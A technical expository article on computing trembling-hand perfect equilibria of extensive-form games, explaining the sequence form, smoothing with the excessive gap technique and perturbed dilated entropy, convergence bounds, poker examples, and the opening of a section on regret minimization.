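# Computing perturbed equilibria of extensive-form games by smoothing and regret minimization, and how far the results are equilibrium refinements

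## Why is a Nash equilibrium not enough in a game with several moves?

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of one strategy for every player such that nobody can gain by changing their own strategy alone. In a game with several moves, such as poker, this definition allows a player to play very badly at points that the equilibrium strategies never reach, as long as no opponent can profit by going there. Since the 1970s game theorists have proposed stricter definitions, called equilibrium refinements, that exclude such play. The best-known refinements assume that every player's hand trembles, so that every action occurs with at least some tiny probability, and select the strategies that the resulting equilibria approach as the trembles shrink to zero.

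For decades people could compute such refinements only in small games. Two papers from Carnegie Mellon University offered ways around this limit. *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2017) and *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2017) adapt the fast iterative methods that poker researchers already used for ordinary Nash equilibria to games with trembles of a fixed small size. Both papers concern two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

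### Game trees and hidden information

An extensive-form game is represented by a tree of moves. Play begins at the root. At each node, either a player chooses an available action or chance does, with known probabilities, as when a dealer turns over a card. Play ends at a leaf, which gives the payoffs. In a zero-sum game, each leaf needs only one number. We take this to be the amount player 1 pays player 2, so player 1 wants it small and player 2 wants it large.

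Hidden information is represented by information sets, which are groups of decision nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart. A poker player with two kings is at a different node for each hand the opponent might have, but cannot tell which one, and so has to act the same way at all of them. The theory also assumes perfect recall, which means that no player forgets what they knew or did earlier. *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, 1999) states this as a condition on the game tree, that all nodes in an information set come after the same earlier moves of the player who acts there.

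A behavioral strategy assigns a probability to every action at each of a player's information sets. It therefore covers even situations the player expects never to face.

### Strategies as sequences

The textbook way to solve such a game is to list every pure strategy and write the payoffs in a matrix. A pure strategy picks one action at each information set, so the number of pure strategies grows exponentially with the number of information sets. A player who receives one of 20 cards and then either bets or passes has 20 information sets and 2²⁰ pure strategies, a little over a million.

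The sequence form avoids the list. Romanovskii described it in 1962, and several others, von Stengel among them, arrived at it independently decades later. It assigns a weight to each sequence of a player's own actions, and the weight is the product of the probabilities of the actions in that sequence. In von Stengel's example player 1 first chooses L or R, and R ends the game. After L, player 2 makes a move that player 1 does not see, and then player 1 chooses S or T. Player 1 has five sequences: the empty one (∅), L, R, LS and LT. If player 1 plays L half the time and follows it with S two times in three, the weights are x(L) = 1/2, x(R) = 1/2, x(LS) = 1/3 and x(LT) = 1/6. Nonnegative weights describe a valid strategy exactly when they satisfy

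x(∅) = 1, x(L) + x(R) = x(∅), x(LS) + x(LT) = x(L).

The weights must satisfy one equation for the start and one for each information set. Perfect recall makes this possible, because only one sequence of the player's own moves then leads to each information set. All the conditions are linear, so the valid weights form a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. This polytope is called a treeplex because it is a tree of probability simplexes, each scaled by the weight of the action above it. The card player with a million pure strategies needs only 41 weights, two for each card and one for the empty sequence.

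The probability of S after L is the ratio of weights x(LS)/x(L). If player 1 never plays L, this ratio is 0/0, and the weights don't determine what player 1 would do after L. This is a problem if we want sensible play everywhere, but not if we only want a Nash equilibrium, which allows a player any behavior at a point that the player's own moves rule out.

Let x be player 1's vector of weights, from the treeplex X, and y player 2's, from the treeplex Y. The expected payment from player 1 to player 2 is then xᵀAy. The matrix A has a row for each sequence of player 1 and a column for each sequence of player 2. Where a pair of sequences leads to a leaf, the entry is the payment at that leaf times the probability of the chance moves on the way (with several such leaves, the sum over them), and all other entries are zero. An equilibrium is a saddle point of this expression:

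min over x in X of max over y in Y of xᵀAy = max over y in Y of min over x in X of xᵀAy.

The number on both sides is the value of the game, and every equilibrium yields it.

To measure how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium, researchers add up what the two players could gain by switching to a best response. Player 2 could gain max xᵀAŷ − xᵀAy, where ŷ ranges over Y, and player 1 could save xᵀAy − min x̂ᵀAy, where x̂ ranges over X. The middle terms cancel, which leaves the Nash gap:

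gap(x, y) = max over ŷ in Y of xᵀAŷ − min over x̂ in X of x̂ᵀAy.

The Nash gap is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, and if it equals ε, neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. Poker researchers often report exploitability instead. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) defines the exploitability of a strategy as the amount by which a best-responding opponent beats the value of the game. The exploitabilities of the two players' strategies sum to the Nash gap.

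### An equilibrium that wastes a mistake

Kroer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-move game that has no chance moves or hidden information. Player 1 can stop or continue. If player 1 stops, both players get 0. If player 1 continues, player 2 can either take, in which case player 1 loses 5, or leave, in which case both get 0.

The expected payment from player 1 to player 2 is 5·x(go)·y(take). Suppose player 1 stops and player 2 plans to leave. Player 1 pays nothing and cannot do better, since no outcome gives player 1 money. Player 2 receives nothing and cannot do better either, since player 1 stops before player 2 can move. So "stop, leave" is a Nash equilibrium. But if player 1 goes on by mistake, player 2 leaves and gives up a payment of 5.

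The Nash gap shows how little the definition restricts player 2 here. Against a given x, player 2's best response is to take, which earns 5·x(go). Against any y, player 1 can pay zero by stopping. Hence gap(x, y) = 5·x(go), which does not depend on y. Every strategy of player 2, from always taking to always leaving, is part of an equilibrium as long as player 1 stops. Driving the Nash gap to zero therefore does not favor any of these strategies over the others.

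In a zero-sum game, a Nash strategy guarantees the value of the game. If the opponent makes a mistake, the strategy may give up the resulting gain, as long as the total does not fall below that value. Koller and Pfeffer noticed this in the 1990s when they ran a sequence-form solver in their own software. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game*, quote their example of a player who is sure of winning $1 against perfect play and is then offered $10,000 by the opponent's blunder. The player may keep playing for the $1 and still be following a Nash strategy.

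Hidden information makes the problem harder to fix. In *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, Miltersen and Sørensen describe a game called Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles a deck of 52 cards. Player 1 may end the game at no cost, or may offer player 2 $1000 for saying correctly whether the top card is the ace of spades. The answer "no" is right 51 times in 52. Gambit, a standard game theory program, returned an equilibrium in which player 2 answers "yes" with certainty. Player 1 can only lose money by making the offer and so declines to make it, which means the bad answer costs player 2 nothing in equilibrium. If player 1 made the offer by mistake, "yes" would win player 2 about $19 on average, while "no" would win about $981.

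Selten proposed in 1965 that the strategies should also form an equilibrium in every subgame, that is, in every part of the tree that can be cut off and treated as a game of its own. This requirement is enough in the stop/leave game, where Player 2's decision is a subgame whose only equilibrium is "take". It fails in Guess-the-Ace. Player 2 does not know which card is on top, so the two possible nodes belong to one information set, and cutting the tree at either node would split that set. The only subgame is therefore the whole game, and Gambit's equilibrium meets the requirement. Such cases are common in games with hidden cards.

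### Trembling hands

Selten returned to the problem in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), where he limited the players' control over their own actions so that play reaches every part of the tree with positive probability. The perturbed game has the same tree, information sets and payoffs as the original, but each player must play every action at every information set with probability at least ξ, a small number called the tremble. ξ has to be small enough that the minimum probabilities at each information set add up to less than one. In sequence form, the weight of a sequence extended by one action must be at least ξ times the weight of the sequence itself, as in x(LS) ≥ ξ·x(L). This condition is linear, so the perturbed strategies form smaller polytopes inside X and Y, and an equilibrium of the perturbed game is again a saddle point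 of xᵀAy.

In the perturbed stop/leave game, x(go) and y(take) must both lie between ξ and 1 − ξ, and the payment is still 5·x(go)·y(take). Player 2 takes with probability at least ξ, so player 1 loses on average by going on and does so with the lowest allowed probability, x(go) = ξ. Because this probability is positive, player 2 gains by taking and does so with the highest allowed probability, y(take) = 1 − ξ. This equilibrium is unique. Player 1 pays 5ξ(1 − ξ) on average, which is just under five cents if the stakes are in dollars and ξ is one percent. As ξ goes to zero, the strategies approach "stop, take", so this limit excludes "stop, leave".

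An extensive-form perfect equilibrium, or EFPE, is a limit of equilibria of perturbed games as the trembles, the minimum probabilities placed on actions, go to zero. Selten's definition lets these minimums differ from action to action. The simplest case is the uniform tremble, which uses the same minimum ξ for every action, and its limits are also EFPEs. Selten proved that every finite game with perfect recall has at least one EFPE and that every EFPE is subgame perfect, though not every subgame perfect equilibrium is an EFPE. The limit must be taken of action probabilities, not of sequence weights, because the weights of two sequences can both go to zero while their ratio, which describes the behavior, converges to a definite number. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives a three-leaf example in which taking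 the limits of the weights separately loses that number.

Trembles can also improve play at information sets that the players do reach. Miltersen and Sørensen solved a three-card poker game in which a player facing a bet may raise by one more dollar. In the equilibrium that Gambit found, player 1 checks with the ace, the best card, and player 2 bluffs with the queen one time in three. Player 1 then calls the bluff instead of raising, because a competent opponent would fold to a raise and player 1 would gain nothing by it. If the opponent calls a raise by mistake with any positive probability ξ, however small, raising earns strictly more than calling.

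Players in an EFPE allow for both their own and their opponents' future mistakes. Van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium (QPE), from *A relation between perfect equilibria in extensive form games and proper equilibria* (1984), is a refinement in which players allow for their opponents' future mistakes but not their own.

### Opponents who err

These examples matter in practice because approximate Nash equilibria became the standard method for building strong poker programs. Libratus used them in January 2017 to beat a team of top professionals at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with no cap on bets. DeepStack, which also beat professionals, relied on them too, as did the winners of the Annual Computer Poker Competition for many years. Human opponents make mistakes, and a Nash equilibrium strategy need not profit from them. Farina, Gatti and Sandholm, in *Practical exact algorithm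 for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games*, note that Libratus used no refinement to exploit its opponents' errors. It won anyway, but a better-chosen equilibrium would have won more at no risk.

More recent work has found that relying on a Nash equilibrium can hurt a player even when the opponent never errs. Strong programs compute a rough strategy for the entire game in advance, called the blueprint, and then solve the current part of the game in more detail during play. To keep the new solution from being worse than the blueprint, a program solves an auxiliary "gadget game", in which the opponent can either enter that part of the game or decline and receive what the blueprint would have conceded. Kubíček and colleagues show what can go wrong with a variant of matching pennies. Player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 by naming the same side and 0 by naming the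 other, or may forfeit and lose 1, which is never sensible. Suppose a poor blueprint forfeits half the time and says heads otherwise. Repeating this blueprint is an equilibrium of one standard gadget game, because player 2 loses nothing by declining to enter, and what player 1 would do after that has no effect on the payoff. In the real game player 2 does enter, and player 1 still forfeits half the time.

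All equilibria of a gadget game are equally good within that game, but they differ greatly in quality when used in the full game. Kubíček and colleagues forced the opponent to enter the subgame with a small positive probability, which is a light form of tremble. In standard benchmark games, this reduced exploitability by more than half in the best cases.

### Why not simply solve a linear program?

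In small games, the saddle point of xᵀAy over two polytopes can be found exactly by solving a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. In sequence form, the size of this program is proportional to the size of the game tree. Early poker programs were built this way. Refinements are also tractable in theory. Ganzfried lists nine, including EFPE and QPE, that algorithms can compute in polynomial time in two-player zero-sum games.

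Linear programming scales poorly to large games. Kroer and colleagues put its practical limit at roughly 10⁸ nodes in the tree, even for plain Nash equilibria. Each step of a solver takes a lot of computation, and the program may not fit in memory. The linear programs for refinements are harder to solve, because they contain trembles so small that ordinary computer arithmetic cannot represent them reliably.

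Iterative methods start from some pair of strategies and improve it over many steps, each taking time at most proportional to the size of the game. The most prominent are counterfactual regret minimization, which makes small local adjustments at every information set, and first-order methods such as the excessive gap technique, which follow gradients of the payoff. These methods reach an equilibrium only in the limit, and in practice the user stops them at some small positive gap.

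When an iterative method halts early, the same weakness also affects points that play reaches only rarely. Suppose the method halts in the stop/leave game with a Nash gap of 0.005. Then x(go) is 0.001, so player 2 moves once in a thousand games, and player 2's choice still has no influence on the gap. A large game has many information sets like this one, reached with a low probability that may or may not be converging to zero. Running the same kind of method on the perturbed game changes the objective. There x(go) is at least ξ, so player 2 widens the gap by leaving, and the method works to close that gap.

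## How does smoothing solve a perturbed game?

The perturbed game is still a saddle-point problem over two treeplexes, but with every simplex shrunk slightly toward its center. A fast iterative method for Nash equilibria can therefore solve it if the method's steps can be computed quickly inside the smaller polytopes. Kroer and colleagues showed how to do this for the excessive gap technique (EGT), which Yurii Nesterov published in 2005.

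### Best responses have corners

Fix a strategy x for player 1. A best-responding player 2 then collects

f(x) = max over y in Y of xᵀAy,

and player 1 wants f(x) to be as small as possible. Likewise player 2 wants φ(y) = min over x in X of xᵀAy to be as large as possible. The Nash gap is f(x) − φ(y).

The function f is hard to minimize because its graph has creases. It is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, one for each pure strategy of player 2, so the graph consists of flat pieces that meet at an angle. In matching pennies, for example, player 1 shows heads with probability p, pays 1 if player 2 names the same side and receives 1 otherwise, so f(p) = |2p − 1|. The equilibrium, p = 1/2, is at the crease. The slope is −2 to its left and 2 to its right, however close p is to 1/2, so a method that follows the slope repeatedly overshoots unless its steps keep shrinking. In general,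 such methods need on the order of 1/ε² steps to come within ε of the minimum.

Nesterov's remedy was to charge player 2 for extreme replies:

f_μ(x) = max over y in Y of { xᵀAy − μ·d(y) }.

Here μ is a positive number and d is a strongly convex function, shifted so that its minimum is zero. In matching pennies, a natural choice for d is the negative entropy, q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) + ln 2, where q is the probability that player 2 names heads. The smoothed function is then μ ln cosh((2p − 1)/μ), a smooth curve with its minimum at p = 1/2. If p is 0.51, player 2's exact best response is to name heads every time. With μ = 0.1, the smoothed best response is to name heads about 60 percent of the time, and this probability changes gradually with p.

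The function d is a distance-generating function. Optimization researchers use that name because d also supplies a measure of how far apart two strategies are, which an algorithm can use to keep its steps short. Two numbers describe how useful it is. The first is the strong convexity modulus σ, the largest number for which

(∇d(y) − ∇d(y′))ᵀ(y − y′) ≥ σ‖y − y′‖²

holds for all y and y′ inside the strategy set. A large σ means a steeply curved bowl. The second is the width Ω, the difference between the largest and smallest values of d on the set. The penalty never exceeds μΩ, so f_μ(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ f_μ(x) + μΩ. In matching pennies Ω is ln 2, and with μ = 0.1 the smoothed function is at most 0.07 too low.

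The gradient of f_μ is A times the smoothed best response, and between two points it changes by at most ‖A‖²/(σμ) times the distance between them. A small μ makes f_μ accurate but lets its gradient change quickly, which again forces short steps. A fixed μ would have to be tiny from the start for the final answer to be accurate.

### The excessive gap technique

EGT starts with heavy smoothing on both sides and reduces it along the way. It uses f with a smoothing weight μ₂ and a matching function for the other player,

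φ_μ₁(y) = min over x in X of { xᵀAy + μ₁·d₁(x) }.

For any pair of strategies, f(x) is at least φ(y). Smoothing lowers f and raises φ, so with enough of it the order can reverse, and f_μ₂(x) ≤ φ_μ₁(y). Nesterov called this the excessive gap condition. Habara, Fukuda and Yamashita (2023), in *Convergence analysis and acceleration of the smoothing methods for solving extensive-form games*, give the short derivation of why it is useful:

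f(x) − φ(y) ≤ f_μ₂(x) + μ₂Ω₂ − φ_μ₁(y) + μ₁Ω₁ ≤ μ₁Ω₁ + μ₂Ω₂.

Any pair that meets the condition has a Nash gap of at most μ₁Ω₁ + μ₂Ω₂. The algorithm preserves the condition while driving both weights toward zero.

The method starts with player 1 at the minimum of d₁, computes player 2's smoothed best response to that point, and moves player 1 one short step against the response. The resulting pair meets the condition if μ₁μ₂ is at least ‖A‖²/(σ₁σ₂). An iteration that shrinks μ₁ uses a step size τ between 0 and 1 and runs as follows.

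1. Compute player 1's smoothed best response x̄ to the current y.
2. Mix it into the current strategy: x̂ = (1 − τ)x + τx̄.
3. Compute player 2's smoothed best response ȳ to x̂, and replace y by (1 − τ)y + τȳ.
4. From x̄, take a step of length τ/((1 − τ)μ₁) against the payoff vector Aȳ, with d₁ penalizing the distance from x̄. Call the result x̃, and replace x by (1 − τ)x + τx̃.
5. Multiply μ₁ by 1 − τ.

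The next iteration swaps the players and shrinks μ₂. The condition survives each iteration as long as τ²/(1 − τ) is at most σ₁σ₂μ₁μ₂/‖A‖², so the steps must become smaller as the weights do. The standard schedule sets τ = 2/(t + 3) at iteration t, starting from t = 0. The weight μ₁ then shrinks by factors of 1/3, 3/5, 5/7 and so on, whose product telescopes. After 100 iterations μ₁ has fallen to 1/101 of its starting value and μ₂ to 1/51. Since these weights bound the gap, the gap falls like 1/T, where T is the number of iterations. Nesterov's exact bound is

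gap ≤ (4‖A‖/(T + 1)) · √(Ω₁Ω₂/(σ₁σ₂)).

With EGT, cutting the guaranteed gap to a tenth takes ten times as many iterations. The standard guarantee for counterfactual regret minimization falls only like 1/√T, so the same improvement takes a hundred times as many. *Better Regularization for Sequential Decision Spaces* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2021) presents EGT alongside mirror prox, Nemirovski's method, which reaches the same faster rate and moves both players at once. Mirror prox takes a trial step, evaluates the payoffs there, repeats the step from the original point with those payoffs, and returns the average of the strategies. It uses the same distance-generating functions as EGT, so whatever makes EGT work in a perturbed game also works for mirror prox.

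The method's speed depends on d. The ratio Ω/σ should be small because the number of iterations grows with it, and a smoothed best response has to be quick to compute because every iteration computes several.

### Dilated entropy

At a single information set, the entropy meets both requirements. Suppose the player has n actions with payoffs g₁, …, gₙ and chooses a distribution q to maximize Σ gᵢqᵢ − μ Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ. The maximizer is the softmax, which makes each qᵢ proportional to exp(gᵢ/μ). The entropy's width is only ln n, and its modulus is 1 when ‖·‖ is the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

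A whole treeplex is harder. The obvious candidate, the squared Euclidean distance, requires a projection onto the full polytope at each step, and the cost of that projection grows faster than the number of sequences. Hoda, Gilpin and colleagues (2010), in *Smoothing Techniques for Computing Nash Equilibria of Sequential Games*, found a way to build a function for the treeplex out of functions for its simplexes. Their function has one term for each simplex:

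d(q) = Σⱼ βⱼ · q_p · dⱼ(qʲ/q_p).

The sum runs over the player's information sets j. The vector qʲ holds the weights of the sequences that end at j, q_p is the weight of the parent sequence that leads to j, and βⱼ is a positive constant. Dividing qʲ by q_p turns the weights into probabilities. The function dⱼ is applied to those probabilities, and the result is scaled down by multiplying by q_p. If every dⱼ is entropy, the formula becomes the dilated entropy, Σⱼ βⱼ Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/q_p).

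The scaling lets the algorithm solve the maximization one information set at a time. At an information set with nothing below it, q_p multiplies the whole local problem, so the best probabilities do not depend on q_p. The algorithm solves that problem by softmax, adds its value, βⱼ ln Σᵢ exp(gᵢ/βⱼ), to the payoff of the parent sequence, and continues upward. A second pass, from the top down, multiplies the probabilities along each path to get the sequence weights.

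In the earlier example, a player chooses L or R and, after L, chooses S or T. Let all constants be 1, and let the payoffs be 0.5 for R, 1 for LS, and 0 for L itself and LT. At the lower information set, softmax gives S probability 0.731, and the value is ln(e + 1), or about 1.313. At the upper one, L is then worth 1.313 and R is worth 0.5, so softmax gives L probability 0.693. The resulting weights are x(L) = 0.693, x(R) = 0.307, x(LS) = 0.507 and x(LT) = 0.186. The computation visits each information set once going up the tree and once going down.

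The constants βⱼ matter for σ. Hoda and colleagues proved that a positive modulus exists, but for general treeplexes they did not say what it is. Kroer, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2017), in *Theoretical and Practical Advances on Smoothing for Extensive-Form Games*, found weights with a good explicit modulus. Their argument starts from the curvature of the dilated entropy in an arbitrary direction h, which one can write as

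Σⱼ βⱼ Σᵢ qᵢ (hᵢ/qᵢ − h_p/q_p)².

The goal is for the curvature to be at least Σ hᵢ²/qᵢ, summed over all sequences. If the weights at a lower information set change in proportion to the parent's weight, the probabilities there stay the same and the set contributes nothing to the curvature. These changes still add to the target sum, so the information sets above must make up the difference, and the constants βⱼ must therefore grow toward the root. One valid choice sets βⱼ to 2 plus twice the largest total for any action at j, where an action's total is the sum of the constants at the information sets directly after it. For four decisions in a row, the constants from last to first are 2, 6, 14 and 30.

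Once the curvature is at least Σ hᵢ²/qᵢ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality finishes the proof. It gives (Σ|hᵢ|)² ≤ (Σ qᵢ)(Σ hᵢ²/qᵢ), and Σ qᵢ is at most M, the largest sum of weights of any strategy in the treeplex. So the modulus is at least 1/M in the ℓ₁ norm. The same function has a modulus of 1 in the Euclidean norm, but the choice of norm also determines ‖A‖. In the ℓ₁ norm ‖A‖ is the largest entry of the matrix, while in the Euclidean norm it can grow with the square root of the product of the numbers of rows and columns.

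### Adding the trembles

With a tremble of ξ, the permitted probabilities at an information set with n actions form a smaller simplex, which Kroer and colleagues mapped onto the full one. Any permitted distribution q has the form

q = (1 − nξ)z + ξ, with z = (q − ξ)/(1 − nξ),

where z is an ordinary distribution and ξ is added to every entry. A player who uses q in effect plays a uniformly random action with probability nξ and follows z the rest of the time. The perturbed distance-generating function is the old one evaluated at the stretched point: d^ξ(q) = d(z).

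The smoothed best response now follows by substitution. The player maximizes Σ gᵢqᵢ − d^ξ(q), which equals

(1 − nξ) Σ gᵢzᵢ − d(z) + ξ Σ gᵢ.

The last term does not depend on z, so the remaining problem is the ordinary one with every payoff multiplied by 1 − nξ. For the entropy the answer is

q = (1 − nξ) · softmax((1 − nξ)g) + ξ.

With three actions, payoffs g = (1, 0, −1) and a tremble of ξ = 0.05, 1 − nξ = 0.85. The softmax of (0.85, 0, −0.85) is about (0.621, 0.265, 0.113), and the response is about (0.578, 0.276, 0.146). Without trembles, the response would be (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). The payoffs are multiplied by 0.85 inside the softmax because the player controls only 85 percent of the probability, so differences in payoff count for less against the penalty. Shrinking the untrembled response toward the center without this factor gives (0.615, 0.258, 0.127), which is feasible but isn't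 the maximizer.

The same two passes work on the treeplex, except that the value passed upward is now the softmax value computed from the scaled payoffs plus ξ Σ gᵢ, the payoff of the forced play. In the example with L, R, S and T and a tremble of 0.05, S now has probability 0.690 and the lower information set passes up a value of 1.291. L has probability 0.654, and the weights of LS and LT are 0.451 and 0.203. The change adds a few multiplications and additions at each information set.

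The fast rate also requires that σ stay away from zero and Ω stay bounded as the simplexes shrink. Kroer and colleagues proved the first by comparing curvatures. When they differentiated the perturbed dilated entropy twice, they found the same sum as before, except that each term carries an extra factor:

qᵢ / ((1 − nξ)(qᵢ − ξq_p)).

The denominator is smaller than the numerator, because 1 − nξ is below 1 and qᵢ − ξq_p is below qᵢ. Every factor is therefore greater than 1, and no term of the sum is negative. In the three-action example, the factors for the first and last actions are about 1.29 and 1.79. The perturbed function curves at least as strongly as the unperturbed one in every direction, so the modulus of 1/M carries over without a new induction over the tree. The comparison also holds when the tremble differs between information sets.

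The perturbation does not increase the width. The point z is farther from the uniform distribution than q is, so it has less entropy. The perturbed function is therefore at least as large as the unperturbed one at the same strategy. Without additive constants, neither function exceeds zero, so the perturbed function's values stay within the range of the unperturbed one.

The construction relies on trembles that bound the probability of an action once play has reached its information set. The polytope for quasi-perfect equilibrium instead bounds the weights of whole sequences, and Kroer and colleagues expected it to need a different smoothing function.

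### How many iterations?

With these ingredients, Kroer and colleagues obtained their main theorem. EGT with the perturbed dilated entropy finds a pair of strategies whose gap in the perturbed game is at most ε after no more than

max|Aᵢⱼ| · √(M_X² · 2^(d_X+2) · M_Y² · 2^(d_Y+2)) · log m / ε

iterations. Substituting their estimate of Ω/σ into Nesterov's inequality produces a further factor of 4, which the printed theorem omits. It does not change how the bound scales.

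The first constant, max|Aᵢⱼ|, is the largest absolute value in the payoff matrix. In a card game with many possible deals, it is far smaller than the largest payoff because the matrix entries are already weighted by the chance probabilities.

M_X and M_Y measure how many information sets a player can reach under a single pure strategy. They grow when chance or the opponent can lead the player to many different information sets, but not with the player's own options, because the probabilities at each information set add up to one. If two players alternate, each moving d times with k actions at every move, the dimension of a player's treeplex is on the order of k²ᵈ, while M is on the order of its square root, kᵈ.

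The exponents d_X and d_Y are the maximum numbers of decisions each player can make after their first. They appear as exponents because the constants βⱼ double from one level to the next. The last constant, m, is the number of actions at the largest information set, and it enters only through its logarithm.

Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, shows how large the bound can be. Each player antes one chip and receives one card. Player 1 checks or raises by one chip, player 2 responds, and after a check and a raise player 1 must call or fold. Nobody can lose more than two chips, and there are six equally likely deals, so the largest entry of A is 1/3. Both players have M = 6. Player 1 can face a second decision and player 2 cannot, so the exponents are 1 and 0. The bound is about 47/ε. For a gap of 0.01 chips that is about 4,700 iterations, or 19,000 with the omitted factor of 4. This is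 a lot for a game with a dozen information sets. In practice EGT needs far fewer if the user tunes the amount of smoothing instead of using the theoretical amount.

The bound does not depend on the tremble ξ, because the matrix is the same for every ξ, the modulus does not fall below 1/M, and the width does not grow. The guarantee is therefore the same for a tremble of one in a million as for one in a hundred. This is an advantage over exact linear programming, where very small trembles cause numerical trouble.

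The guarantee covers only the gap in the perturbed game, though, where both players' deviations must respect the trembles, and it constrains play at any one information set only weakly. In the stop/leave game with ξ = 0.01, player 2 can leave as often as the rules permit and widen the perturbed gap by only about 0.05. To rule out that mistake, a user has to set ε below 0.05, and the required ε shrinks in proportion to ξ. The number of iterations that guarantees sensible play after a rare mistake therefore does grow as the tremble shrinks.

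### Better smoothing functions

The weakest part of the bound is the factor that doubles with each level of the tree. It matters little in games that branch heavily, where the number of information sets also grows exponentially with depth. But in a game where one player makes many decisions in a row, it makes the bound exponential in the size of the game.

Farina and colleagues removed it in 2021 with a function that applies the ordinary entropy to all the sequences at once, using a suitable constant for each sequence. On the treeplex, this function equals a dilated entropy whose constants follow the rule "1 plus the largest total below", so the two-pass computation still works. For four decisions in a row, the constants are 4, 3, 2 and 1 from first to last, compared with 30, 14, 6 and 2. The modulus is still 1/M.

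Later papers differ on the resulting ratio Ω/σ. Habara and colleagues give M³ ln m, while Fan, Kroer and Farina (2024), in *On the Optimality of Dilated Entropy and Lower Bounds for Online Learning*, list it as on the order of M² log m. A chain of D decisions, each a choice to stop or continue, supports the cubic figure as the worst case, because M is about D, the function's largest value grows like D², and its modulus falls like 1/D. Habara and colleagues then improved the ratio to M² ln n, where n is the number of sequences, by dropping a linear term that served only to make the function's minimum zero.

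Fan and colleagues returned to the simplest dilated entropy, with every βⱼ equal to 1. Nobody had a good estimate of its modulus in the ℓ₁ norm. They replaced that norm with one defined on the game tree, which adds absolute values across a player's own actions but takes the maximum over what chance or the opponent may do next. In this norm the modulus is 1 and the width is at most ln|V|, where |V| is the number of the player's pure strategies. Strategies count as one if they differ only in parts of the tree that the player's own moves rule out. They also proved a lower bound on the ratio of width to modulus for every distance-generating function in this norm, and the simplest dilated entropy is within logarithmic factors of that bound.

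A better ratio does not always give EGT a better bound, because changing the norm also changes ‖A‖. Suppose two players each receive one of 20 different cards and then simultaneously make one two-way choice, for payoffs between 0 and 1. The ratio of Fan and colleagues is 20 ln 2, or about 14, and ‖A‖ can be as large as 1, so the product can reach about 14. The older ratio is 1,600 ln 2, or about 1,100, but the largest entry of A is at most 1/380, so the product is at most about 3. The older bound is smaller here because it accounts for how thinly chance spreads the payoffs. In games with long sequences of decisions and few chance moves, the newer analysis gives the smaller bound.

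These functions were all designed for games without trembles, but the curvature comparison holds term by term for any positive constants βⱼ. The same stretching of each simplex therefore extends them to perturbed games without reducing the modulus or increasing the width.

### Speed in practice

For years first-order methods had better guarantees than counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) but ran slower. One reason is that CFR's bound grows only linearly with the number of information sets, while EGT's contains the product of M_X and M_Y, which favors CFR when a rough solution of a large game is enough. In their 2017 paper on dilated entropy, Kroer and colleagues reported that EGT with a tuned amount of smoothing beat both CFR and its faster variant CFR+ at every stage, on four versions of a small poker game with 6 to 30 cards. The journal version, *Faster algorithms for extensive-form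 game solving via improved smoothing functions*, reports more modestly that EGT beats CFR in large games, but only because of its aggressive step sizes, and that CFR+ is still faster than EGT.

EGT can also take more aggressive steps than those in the schedule τ = 2/(t + 3), which the proof uses to cover the worst case. A program can check the excessive gap condition directly, because the smoothed best responses give both sides of it. The aggressive version starts with τ = 0.5 and keeps that value until a step breaks the condition, then undoes the step and halves τ. It also always shrinks the larger of the two smoothing weights instead of alternating between them.

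Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Large Sequential Games with the Excessive Gap Technique*, tried this on two endgames that Libratus had played against the professionals, with 54 million and 176 million leaves. Aggressive EGT and CFR+ both took about 400 iterations to reach the target gap of one thousandth of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. In the smaller endgame, EGT with the standard schedule and plain CFR each took about 3,000. But an iteration of aggressive EGT evaluates payoffs over the game tree four times, and an iteration of CFR+ does so twice. In total, aggressive EGT needed about 1,800 evaluations and CFR+ about 800. CFR+ began to slow down late in the run on the smaller endgame, whereas EGT is guaranteed to converge at a rate of 1/T or faster.

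Habara and colleagues combined the two methods by running CFR+ for the first tenth of the iterations, recentering the entropy so that its minimum lay at the CFR+ solution, and running EGT for the rest. Smoothing would introduce no error if the center were an exact equilibrium, so a center near an equilibrium should make the smoothed problem more accurate from the start. In Kuhn poker and two sizes of Leduc hold'em, a slightly larger toy poker game, the combination converged faster than CFR+ alone. On the larger games, EGT without the recentering had been slower than CFR+. They have no proof that recentering speeds up convergence.

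These comparisons all used games without trembles. Kroer and colleagues ran the one test of EGT on perturbed games, also on a version of Leduc hold'em, and found that the trembles had almost no effect on the speed of convergence until EGT had solved the perturbed game.

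## How does regret minimization solve a perturbed game?

Smoothing works on the whole treeplex at once. Counterfactual regret minimization breaks the game into individual decisions and improves the strategy at each one by a simple rule, with no step sizes to tune. Changing two formulas in the algorithm adds trembles.

### Regret

Suppose a player faces the same decision again and again, with n actions to choose from. In round t the player picks a distribution qᵗ over the actions and then learns their payoffs gᵗ, which may change from round to round. The regret for action i after T rounds is

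Rᵢ = Σₜ (gᵢᵗ − gᵗ·qᵗ),

the amount the player would have gained by playing i every time. The external regret is the largest of these numbers. A regret minimizer is a method of choosing qᵗ that keeps the external regret growing more slowly than T whatever the payoffs turn out to be, so that the average regret per round goes to zero.

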